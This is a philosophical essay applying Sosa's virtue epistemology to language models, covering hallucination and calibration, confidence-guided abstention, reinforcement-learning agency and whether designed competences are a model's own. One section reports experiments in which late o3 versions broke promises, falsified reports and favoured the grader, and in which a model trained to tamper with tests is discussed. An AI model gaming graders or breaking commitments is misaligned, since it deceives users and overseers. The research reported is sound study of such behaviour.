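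Sosa replies that further levels may add something, but that the gains soon end because human competence fails at higher levels. He adds that nobody is at fault for failing to do what no human can do. Suppose Diana would hit half of the animals that tempt her if she shot at them all, but hits 90% of those she chooses to shoot at. Choosing raises her hit rate by 40 percentage points, while a perfect check on her choices could add at most another 10.

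Buhr and colleagues think this will not satisfy someone who wants assurance as well as reliability, since the chain still ends in a judgement that is merely apt. They propose ending the chain with reflective abilities, such as checking whether one's beliefs fit together, which they think produce confidence just by being used. But they accept that these abilities are fallible, so a sceptic could question their reliability too. Sosa's reply seems sufficient if full aptness is meant as a better grade of success and not as a guarantee. The definition above requires the judgement that guides Diana to be competent, but not fully apt.

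### Why tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call confident, plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Pretraining partly explains why language models get facts wrong. A model can learn a stranger's birthday only by seeing it in the training text, because nothing else there helps to predict it. Kalai and his co-authors argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

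Models could learn to say "I don't know" during post-training, but they still guess afterward. The paper attributes this to the tests that developers use to compare models. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while an abstention always scores zero, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests that the paper examines grade this way, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty. The argument also applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, if the checking program gives abstentions the same zero as wrong answers. A later version of the paper appeared in the journal *Nature* in May 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

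In Sosa's terms, such a test sets no standard for acceptable risk. He says the same of quiz shows, where a contestant has no reason not to guess. A model that guesses on every question is therefore choosing its attempts well for that test. Guessing becomes a fault when a wrong answer is worse than none, as when someone asks the model about a drug dose.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

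*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. The same 60% chance is worth taking under a lower threshold:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
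|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The rule also discourages excessive caution, since abstaining at 80% confidence when *t* is 0.75 gives up an expected 0.2 points. It therefore discourages both of the mistakes that Diana can make. But a model can only follow the rule well if its confidence roughly matches its chance of being correct. A model that is 80% confident when its real chance is 60% will answer, and lose 0.6 points on average.

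### How well models estimate their chances

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In recent measurements, calibration varies a great deal between models.

The closest parallel to Diana is in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026 the researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After they removed those already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, or 10.3%, and the researchers checked the proofs by computer.

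Solving nine open problems is a considerable achievement, but the model judged its chances poorly. It was better at ranking the problems by how likely it was to solve them. It solved four of the 17 to which it had given at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure is uncertain because several of the nine solutions were closely related. The way the model chose the problems probably explains some of its overconfidence, since anyone who picks the tasks that look easiest will tend to pick ones they have underestimated.

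The errors are smaller on ordinary questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Under a threshold of 0.9, it would answer nearly everything and lose about 0.8 points per question. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried.

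*ConfidenceBench* (Ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 slightly older models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed among four options and always said 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models scored worse than someone guessing and always saying 25% would.

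*ConfidenceBench* included some questions that were meant to be unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models usually gave 25% as their confidence on these but were right far more often, perhaps because some options were more typical than others. Similarly, someone reading the bottom line of an eye chart can give better answers than they realise.

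### Whether the judgement guided the answer

Good calibration is not enough to show that a judgement guided an answer. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so that confidence can't guide the choice of when to answer.

Even a model whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones may not use it. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, but phrases every one as a flat assertion. In the study of open conjectures, the model's probability estimates helped decide which problems went on the list, but it then attempted all of them, whatever probability it had given them.

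The timing objection applies here too. If a model writes its answer and then a confidence figure, the figure cannot have guided the answer. Something inside the network might have guided both, but researchers have to examine the network's internals or intervene on them to find out.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to answer. The researchers first gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions and measured confidence as the probability each model gave its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been low, and confidence predicted abstention far better than the other factors tested, such as the question's topic. When the researchers told the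 models to answer only above a stated confidence threshold, the models also used their confidence to apply it.

The intervention used Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity just before confident answers and just before unconfident ones, then took the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. They could also read information about confidence from the activity before the answer appeared, which is early enough to guide the decision to answer or abstain.

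The intervention results warrant some caution because the researchers defined a confident answer partly by how little probability the model gave to abstaining. The difference they added may therefore have contained a plain tendency not to abstain, as well as an estimate of being right. The results with the original questions don't have this problem, because the researchers measured confidence before abstaining was an option. Together, the experiments make it likely that something like an estimate of success influences whether these models answer.

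Full aptness requires more than influence. Liz Gutiérrez (2022) points out in *Sosa's AAA Model and Epistemic Double Effects* that the right kind of causation must occur twice, between the competence and the success and between the judgement and the aptness. Either link could be deviant. If Diana's judgement that a shot would be apt excited her so much that the bowstring slipped from her fingers, the judgement would have caused the shot without guiding it. A model's adjustment to a new threshold is some evidence against this sort of accident, since a slip would not vary with the instructions.

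The estimate would also have to be about whether the model would succeed through its competence, which is what Diana judges about her shot. These experiments measure confidence that an answer is correct. A model that has memorised a leaked mathematics problem may be rightly confident of its answer, but that confidence doesn't show that its success would manifest memory and not reasoning. A tester could check whether a model can make that distinction by asking it to predict how it would do on the same problem with different numbers, and then giving it the altered problem.

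## Whether training produces aims and skills or mere dispositions

A sharp knife is disposed to cut, but it has no aim, so if it slips off a tomato, the failure is the cook's. Sosa's standards apply only to performances, which have aims, so a network needs an aim of some kind before any of its outputs can be apt. An aim may still not be enough for skill, since few people would call a heart skilled even though it has the aim of pumping blood.

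### Aims without intentions

Sosa allows for aims without intentions. A heart's aim is functional, and a standard explanation of such aims appeals to history. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and reproduce. Hearts also thump, but that isn't why animals have them, so thumping isn't a heart's function.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Butlin argues that learning from feedback can produce functions too. Training a network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and alters the others. But something can last because of an effect without having that effect as its function. In Christopher Boorse's example, a leak in a gas hose lasts because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, yet poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Butlin, following Nicholas Shea, thinks learning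 is closer to natural selection than to the leak, because it builds complex features that bring about their results in many different conditions.

Fred Dretske uses learning to explain what makes behaviour an action. Suppose a bird's visual system goes into a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, finds them tasty and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Learning connected the state to the pecking because the state occurs when red pellets are present. Dretske concludes that the state now has the function of indicating red pellets, which makes it a simple thought about them. He counts the pecking as an action because this thought controls it.

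A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating, but an engineer made that connection, so Dretske doesn't count the switching as an action. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter when evolution or design can produce the same arrangement. One reply is that learning makes a system partly independent of what its designers knew, and that independence also matters for whether its competences are its own. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning, although he had discussed learning networks in a book five years earlier.

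Training on labelled pictures adjusted the weights of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to make the correct label, out of 1,000, more probable. Butlin points out that AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation. But AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything, so Butlin thinks meeting Dretske's conditions isn't enough for agency.

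If labelling pictures correctly is AlexNet's function, its labelling may still count as a performance in Sosa's sense, and a correct label can be a success that manifests a competence, just as a heartbeat can. AlexNet would then have an aim of its own, unlike a knife, whose only aims are those of its makers and users, but this wouldn't make its labels intentional actions.

### From functions to goals

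Butlin thinks reinforcement learning can provide what AlexNet lacks. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input and the outputs have no effect on later inputs. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a score, and the system's outputs affect its later inputs.

His main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, which is the total reward it can expect from then on. After each action, the learning program moves this estimate in the direction of the error

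*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and *γ* is a number, usually just below 1, that discounts later rewards.

Suppose opening a door scores 10 points and picking up its key scores nothing. All the estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. When the system first opens the door, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. The system comes to pick up the key, even though that scores nothing itself, because it leads to opening the door.

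Butlin holds that something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. He thinks such a system has a goal because we can explain its individual actions by what they contribute over a whole series of actions. AlexNet, in his view, only has features with functions.

On this view, a system remains an agent after its developers stop training it, because its past learning still explains its outputs. The same reasoning has the less welcome consequence that two networks could play identically, and in principle even have the same weights, when only one of them is an agent. Suppose a second network learns by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves, and ends up playing exactly as DQN does. Butlin denies that this network is an agent, because its training did not depend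 on what any move led to.

This is easier to accept for goals than for competences. A competence is a disposition to succeed, and the copyist would win as often as DQN in the same conditions. But if Butlin is right, the copyist doesn't have winning as its own goal, because its training gave it only the function of matching another system's moves. The case is realistic, since developers often train one language model on the written reasoning of another.

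Most language models go through both kinds of training. Pretraining resembles AlexNet's training, because the training text supplies the correct next token and the model's guess doesn't change the text. Butlin therefore concluded in 2022 that base models such as GPT-3 are not agents. When people use them to generate long texts, each output becomes part of the next input, but pretraining gives a model no chance to learn to exploit this.

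Reinforcement learning in post-training scores the model's whole answer, so a token can become more probable because of what usually follows it. This seems to meet Butlin's condition for agency. Butlin finds no agency in choosing between slot machines, where no choice changes the next situation. The model's task would resemble this if the whole answer were treated as a single action, but that description ignores that the model writes the answer token by token, and it doesn't fit a model that runs a command, reads the result and decides what to run next.

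Butlin also holds that systems become agents gradually, as learning of the right kind explains more of what they do. A post-trained model might check its code before submitting it because checking led to higher scores, while it learned to spell in pretraining. Its aims and abilities may therefore have different origins. If Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more often, such training could give the model a goal without much new skill.

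Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. A language model does something similar when it writes out where each option would lead and then chooses, provided that what it writes actually guides the choice.

### Good at the task or good at pleasing the grader?

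Even if reinforcement learning gives a network a goal, its history may not settle which goal. The game-playing agents that ran past the coin had learned to run to the right. A language model might learn to satisfy the grader, the program that scores its outputs, and do the task only because the grader rewards it. As long as the grader rewards good work, that model would behave the same way as one that aims to do the task.

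In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. They then changed what each version believed about the grader by training it further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers.

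For each comparison they made two copies of a version. One copy learned, for instance, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones, while the other learned the reverse. Both preferences had to be there because, in early experiments, models that learned what one party wanted tended to infer that the others wanted it too. If *R*₁ is how often the first copy uses double quotation marks and *R*₂ how often the second does, the pull of the grader is

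Δ = logit *R*₁ − logit *R*₂, where logit *r* = ln(*r*/(1 − *r*))

A positive Δ means the model favors the grader's preference. Using logits keeps the measure informative even when a model already uses one style nearly all the time.

To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly distinguished them, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

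Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on o3 increased on average from the early to the late versions, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. o3's behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. This counts against the suggestion that later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have affected every conflict. However, the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main tests.

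A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish its coding task only by using it. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting the task done at any cost and the other wanting honesty. The model broke its promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Believing the grader rewards honesty |
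|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, gave a similar result. These versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, so the percentages don't describe the released model's honesty.

Reinforcement learning need not have replaced skill at programming with skill at pleasing graders. Code with the quotation marks the grader rewards still has to work, and writing working code takes competence at programming. An archer who cares only about the prize money can hit the target just as aptly as one who loves archery. o3 therefore differs from the agents that ran past the coin, which were bad at reaching the coin once it moved. The late version was apparently able both to finish the task and to keep its promise, and its beliefs about the grader affected which it did.

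The two skills separate when a grader is easy to fool. If a model makes a program pass its tests by tampering with them, the pass manifests skill at satisfying the grader but not at solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat in this way. When the documents concerned a harmless choice of coding style, its choices shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Learning to cheat on tests seems to have made it more responsive to graders in general.

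These results also show a limit of Butlin's account. He explains a reinforcement learner's actions by their contribution to greater reward, which would give the early and late versions of o3 the same goal. But a model can learn to do what earns reward without having any representation of reward, and the two versions behaved very differently when the grader's wishes conflicted with someone else's. To find out which goal a network has, it helps to know both how it learned and what it would do if the possible goals called for different actions.

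### Habit and skill

A network with a goal might still pursue it by mere habit. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished habit from skill in 1949, and *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, by Kasirzadeh and McGeer, applies the distinction to AI. Reciting the alphabet is a habit, and each recital repeats the last. A skilled mountaineer watches what she is doing and adapts to the rock and the weather. For Ryle, "the agent is still learning" whenever she exercises a skill.

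Ryle thought that habits come from drill, which works by repetition, and skills from training, which develops the pupil's own judgement through criticism and example. Neural network training often looks more like Ryle's drill. Pretraining, for instance, repeats the same kind of correction an enormous number of times. Yet the result doesn't look much like a habit. Ryle said that a skill shows itself in endlessly varied ways, and language models answer questions that nobody has asked before. Changing the numbers in familiar problems also usually harms their performance less than it should if they had only a huge collection of habits that together look like skill. It seems more likely that drill on a large enough scale can produce some of what Ryle thought only training could.

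Kasirzadeh and McGeer draw a broader contrast between object-centred dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass, and the abilities of agents. A glass doesn't have to do anything to be fragile, whereas agents' habits and skills take practice to acquire and fade without it. They put old-fashioned rule-based programs in the same category as the glass. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, used fixed rules to transform what people typed. A rule-based chess program that has repeatedly lost to the same strategy will keep losing to it.

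Reinforcement learners are different because they acquire their abilities by acting and receiving feedback. Kasirzadeh and McGeer call these abilities "blended", since they resemble human habits and skills in some ways and neither in others:

- People learn in varied real situations with the help of teachers, whereas simpler reinforcement learners depend on their training data. But a trained system can pass on its entire ability at once, by copying.
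- A pianist who stops practising gets worse. A trained network doesn't.
- A network doesn't get tired or nervous, but it can fail when conditions differ slightly from those of its training, and people find it hard to predict when.
- A skilled driver soon adjusts to a strange car or to driving on the other side of the road. Simpler networks can't make adjustments like these, and more advanced ones make them only partly.

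Networks can be copied and don't get rusty, which is a bigger problem for the account than these comparisons suggest. Suppose developers train a network to play Go, fix its weights and copy them to a second machine. Like the chess program, the copy has never practised, won't get worse if nobody uses it and won't learn from its defeats. The main remaining difference is that the copy's ability ultimately comes from practice, though not its own. If that is enough to make the ability a skill, a skill doesn't have to be something its owner is still developing. If it isn't, fixing the weights turned an agent's ability into an object's disposition, even though the network still plays the same moves.

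### Learning with fixed weights

Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that skill requires continued learning. Skilled people cope with an endless variety of circumstances, and it is hard to believe that anyone's brain is set up at any one moment to handle all of them. They conclude that a skill's flexibility is spread out over time. For example, a climber can handle next year's mountains because climbing this year's will have changed her.

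A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, but its earlier attempts become part of its input. Suppose a model writes a program, runs it, reads an error message, works out that it misunderstood a file format and rewrites the program. Later in the conversation, it handles a similar file correctly the first time. Its earlier performance has modified its later one, as Ryle required.

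A thermostat also responds to the results of its own actions, so responding to feedback can't be enough. But a thermostat always follows the same rule for switching the heating on or off, whereas the model changed how it went about the task. A tester could look for this ability by inventing a notation absent from the training data, correcting the model's mistakes in it, and then giving it new problems that require the same lesson. Improvement on those problems would be better evidence of learning than an apology followed by a corrected answer.

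What a model learns during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it. Zharov (2026), in *Turing Test as an Epistemological Trap*, makes a similar complaint about corrections. The model apologises and gives the right answer, but the next person to ask the same question is just as likely to get the wrong one. Zharov calls this pseudo-self-correction, because the experience of the mistake doesn't become part of the system that made it.

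This is a real limitation, but it seems to affect whether a model can improve its skills more than whether it has any. If an illness left a surgeon unable to form lasting memories, she might operate as well as ever the next day and adapt to complications. She would stop improving and eventually fall behind her profession, but it would be strange to say she lost her skill the day she fell ill. A model with fixed weights is in a similar position. Skill probably includes continuing to learn during a task, but skills grow through learning that lasts from one task to the next.

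### Does skill require knowledge?

Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, define skill at an activity as a disposition to form the knowledge needed to guide it. A good cricketer facing a ball at up to 160 kilometres an hour uses the movement of the bowler's arm to predict where the ball will go. Her skill shows first in this knowledge and then in the stroke it guides. The theory allows skill to be flexible, because the same disposition produces different knowledge in each new situation.

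This account also explains why strength isn't skill. If two people lift weights with the same technique, and one manages 100 pounds and the other 150, they differ in ability but may be equally skilled. Similarly, an AI model that does better only because its users can afford to run it a thousand times may have more ability without having more skill.

If skills are dispositions to know, as Stanley and Williamson hold, a model's weights could stay fixed and still be the basis of a skill. But the model would need to know things, and philosophers mostly doubt that language models do. Sosa can't define competence this way without circularity, because he explains knowledge in terms of competence. Stanley and Williamson avoid a similar circle by calling skills dispositions rather than competences.

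Pavese, in *The Epistemology of Skills*, thinks this makes skill too much like perception, which also yields knowledge but which healthy people can't help developing. On her narrower view, a person learns a skill actively and controls it, and the skill includes a lasting state of knowledge that practice and advice can revise. Reaching the highest level takes deliberate practice, which means looking for one's mistakes, thinking of ways to fix them and trying those out. She says that rote repetition and reinforcement learning are enough only for a habit.

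A trained network shows some signs of skill. Being able to fail on purpose is a sign of control, and a language model can write a deliberately bad poem or play like a beginner, just as a good chess player can choose to lose. It can also take advice. But when its weights change, a program makes the changes, and the network doesn't have to diagnose its own mistakes. If it does the reasoned revision that Pavese describes, it does so within a conversation, which doesn't change the weights. People usually improve a skill and retain the improvement through the same process, but in most language models the two are separate.

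Pavese argues that a learner starting to practise need only do the thing, intentionally or not. She is answering the puzzle that practising the piano seems to require playing it intentionally, which already takes some skill, so a complete beginner could never start. Her answer fits networks surprisingly well, because reinforcement learning often begins this way. The model happens to produce a few correct solutions, and the training program makes whatever led to them more probable.

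Pavese's conditions apply only to skill in a narrow sense, while Sosa's competences include perception, which nobody acquires by deliberate practice. A network that did not meet her conditions could still have competences in Sosa's sense, and its successes could still be apt.

Helliwell, in *Can AI Create with flair?*, defends a less demanding view of skill. The philosopher Berys Gaut describes a skill as an ability that not everyone has, that counts as an accomplishment, and that one can practise and learn. Helliwell argues that image generators can meet all four conditions without understanding what they do, just as some excellent athletes can't explain what they do well enough to coach anyone. Helliwell adds that they don't need to be full agents, because a system can act with a purpose without having intentions.

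Some of these conditions are easy to meet. Helliwell takes practice to mean repeated exercise, so a knife in daily use would meet that condition, though she allows that we might also require improvement. The requirement of learning does more to exclude the knife. Her argument that such systems can evaluate their own work is weaker. In a generative adversarial network, one part produces images and another scores them, and training uses the scores to improve the first part. But developers usually discard the scoring part afterwards, so the generator then produces images that nothing in the system evaluates. The case for skill without agency is stronger than this example suggests. AlexNet learned to recognise pandas, and does so reliably in pictures it was not trained on, whether or not it has any goals.

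### Motive and character

Zharov would say all of this leaves out what makes an ability a virtue. He follows Linda Zagzebski more than Sosa in requiring a good motive for knowledge. An honest person says "I don't know" because she cares about the truth, whereas he argues that a model may learn to say it only because its developers rewarded it for making fewer mistakes. He expects the model to reproduce the pattern without grasping the principle, and so to fail in situations its training didn't cover. He adds that models contradict themselves from one prompt to another, and that the reasons they give are often not what produced their answers.

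Some of these claims are too sweeping. Zharov denies that a language model has any representation of how reliable it is on a given subject, but Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence helps determine whether it answers or abstains. Networks also solve many problems that their training didn't include. The point about motive is harder to answer, and the experiments on o3 support it. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and usually broke it otherwise. But Sosa's theory doesn't require good motives, so someone who learns history only to win quizzes can still know when a battle took place.

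Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that good behaviour during evaluation doesn't show what disposition produced it. Aristotle similarly distinguished a virtuous person from one who does the right thing against her inclinations, although the two may act the same way. Reinforcement learning does change a network internally, as upbringing changes a person, but the important question is whether it makes the network sensitive to the reasons for behaving well or only to signs of what evaluators approve of.

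Zare thinks character also requires things that current language models lack:

- something at stake for the system itself, such as a battery that can really run out;
- a past that shapes how it responds, and not just a record that it can look up;
- a lasting model of itself that ties this history to its values.

Even if all of this is right, it counts against character but not against skill. Aristotle thought that someone who makes mistakes on purpose may be a better craftsman than someone who can't help making them, but that deliberate wrongdoing counts against a person's virtue. A builder who turns down a job still has his skill, but someone who gives only when it suits him isn't generous. The late version of o3 could therefore be a skilled programmer without being honest, since its competence at programming doesn't depend on why it programs.

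Zare proposes a test for telling a settled disposition from conformity. Researchers would push a model's internal activity away from its usual state for a while, then stop, without repeating the original prompt or any hint of reward. They would do the same to a second system that behaves equally well under evaluation for another reason, such as an instruction in its prompt. If only the first returned to behaving well, that would be evidence of a disposition that doesn't depend on the evaluation. But bad dispositions can be as stable as good ones, so researchers would still have to judge the behaviour the model returned to.

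## Whether being designed and trained by others stops a competence from being one's own

Suppose a network has aims and reliable abilities, and its successes manifest those abilities. Other people still chose its training data, its scoring and its size, and the network had no control over those choices. One could argue from this that whatever it does well is its makers' doing. Philosophers have developed this kind of argument most fully for moral responsibility, so it needs some adapting before it applies to competence.

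### The argument from design

Many arguments against holding robots responsible are based on something robots lack, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer. Roboticists can reply that they will build it into the next generation. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by supposing that robots have every capacity proposed as a requirement for responsibility, including emotions and critical reflection on their own values. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible, because of how they came to have these capacities.

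They rely on an example from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly erase Beth's values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele holds that although the two now have the same values, Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because of how Beth acquired hers.

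Mele calls a value compelled, roughly, when a person cannot get rid of it and did not arrange to have it. A new robot has no earlier values to erase, but Mele also imagines a devil who creates someone with values she can never shed, and he counts those as compelled too. The argument against responsible robots then goes as follows:

1. An agent is morally responsible for an action only if it is autonomous with respect to the values behind that action.
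2. No agent is autonomous with respect to a compelled value.
3. Designers give a robot its basic goals, and the robot cannot get rid of them, so these goals are compelled.
4. Everything the robot does stems from these goals.
5. Therefore, the robot is not morally responsible for anything it does.

Hakli and Mäkelä don't think it helps if the robot learns. They argue that a robot with no goals would do nothing, so it would never learn. Someone has to program a reinforcement learner's reward function, which they regard as one of its desires. They contrast the robot with a mercenary who got his values from a tyrannical father but comes to hate killing and becomes a peace activist. They returned to the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), where they also ask whether people and robots could form a group that is responsible for what it does.

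The claim about reward functions doesn't fit language models very well. A deployed model normally runs without any reward, and nobody wrote in the goals it acquired in training. Developers often have to run experiments to find out what those goals are, as researchers did with o3. But the model can't get rid of them by its own efforts, and this may be enough for Hakli and Mäkelä, because Mele's definition doesn't require that anyone intended the compulsion. However, people can't shed their aversion to pain either, so Hakli and Mäkelä would have to show that evolution is a better source of values than training.

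*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) compares design to covert manipulation, in which someone secretly shapes another person's desires so that the person willingly does what the manipulator wants. A design similarly determines which options a machine considers and what it values in them. People also set up companies for a purpose, but a company has human members whose wills do not come from its design and who can change its aims.

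Courtenage argues that a machine cannot escape its design by choosing at random, because its designers decided that it should follow a random number. It cannot escape by rewriting its own code either, because it would judge any change by standards that came from the original design. He allows that a loose enough design might leave room for responsibility, but doesn't say how loose. General-purpose language models may be the best candidates, since their developers don't know in advance what most users will ask for.

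### Diana and the zygote

Another of Mele's cases is closer to that of a robot, because nobody overrides values the agent already had. Schlosser discusses it in detail in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, assembles a zygote atom by atom and places it in a woman called Mary. Diana has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do everything she wants him to. Ernie grows up sane, self-controlled and good at reasoning.

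Mele uses the case in an argument about determinism. Ernie does not seem responsible for anything he does. But he does not seem significantly different from anyone else in a deterministic universe, since nobody chooses their own zygote. If both claims are true, nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

Philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism must reject one of the claims. John Martin Fischer insists that Ernie is responsible, even though he and Mark Ravizza defend one of the best-known historical theories of control. On their theory, the mechanism behind an action must respond to reasons and must also be the agent's own, which it is not if someone put it there by hypnosis or brainwashing. But Diana did not bypass Ernie's own judgement, because Ernie did not exist yet. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that Fischer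 says much the same about Derk Pereboom's character Plum, whom neuroscientists program at the start of his life to reason selfishly.

So even a historical theory need not rule out designed agents. Fischer and Ravizza's theory also requires that agents come to see themselves as responsible for what they do, as children learn to. On their account, a network that never came to see itself this way would not own its mechanisms, whether or not anyone had designed it.

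Schlosser instead rejects the claim that Ernie is no different from anyone else. A zygote contains far too little to determine thirty years of behaviour, so Diana must also have chosen a time and place in which everything Ernie meets will affect him as she planned. If Eduard is the sort of man who breaks promises, he seems just as responsible for breaking one whether Diana set up the occasion or it arose by chance. But Schlosser thinks it matters a great deal if she also arranged everything that made him that sort of man.

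Developers, like Diana, arrange the circumstances that form a network, but they have much less control over its behaviour than she has over Ernie's. They can't work out what the network will do, which is why they test it after training, and they don't arrange the questions that users will ask.

Gudmunsen took a stricter view of designers in a 2023 thesis, proposing that an agent is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source of it, meaning roughly the factor most reliably connected with it across different circumstances. Parents are not the causal source of what their children do, because they have so little control over which genes they pass on. But designers are the causal source of what their systems do, because they would have built a system differently if they had wanted it to do something else. They would also have adjusted the design to get the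 same result under different conditions, just as someone designing golf balls for the Moon would make them heavier. Gudmunsen concluded that no existing machine-learning system is autonomous, but that artificial agents might become so through a process like evolution.

In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that designed agents can be responsible on all mainstream theories of responsibility. Philosophers have replied to cases like Ernie's in several ways, and he argues that each reply leaves room for designing a responsible agent, though some make it much harder than others. For example, if Ernie is responsible, designers may only need to give an agent the right capacities. If Ernie is not responsible, because Diana is the causal source of his actions, designers must also avoid being the causal source of their agent's actions.

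The golf-ball argument is more convincing for a network's general abilities than for its particular outputs. A model can do mathematics because its developers wanted it to, and they would have changed the training if it had failed. But if it proves a theorem that none of them had thought about, and chooses one of several possible proofs, the weights and the problem explain that choice much better than the developers' wishes do.

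### Which premises carry over to competence?

Mele's story of Beth shows that a person's competence can be her own even if she isn't responsible for the values that lead her to use it. The brainwashers changed Beth's values but left her talent for philosophy alone. If she now writes an excellent paper, its excellence manifests her competence as a philosopher. We might hesitate to praise her dedication or to blame her for neglecting her friends, but we would still credit her, and not the brainwashers, with the paper.

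Suppose they had left her values alone and made her fluent in Portuguese overnight. She flies to Lisbon, orders grilled sardines and gets them. She did nothing to earn her fluency, but she understands the waiter and can rephrase her order if he mishears. Her success manifests a competence that seems to be her own, since it is hard to see who else it could belong to.

The claims about where a robot's goals come from have close parallels for competence, since trainers bring about a network's abilities and the network can't refuse them. But the demand for autonomous values does not apply to competence, because aptness doesn't depend on whether the performer chose its aims freely. Sosa allows that an assassin's shot can be fully apt, and the same is true of a shot by a conscript who learned to shoot because a sergeant bullied him.

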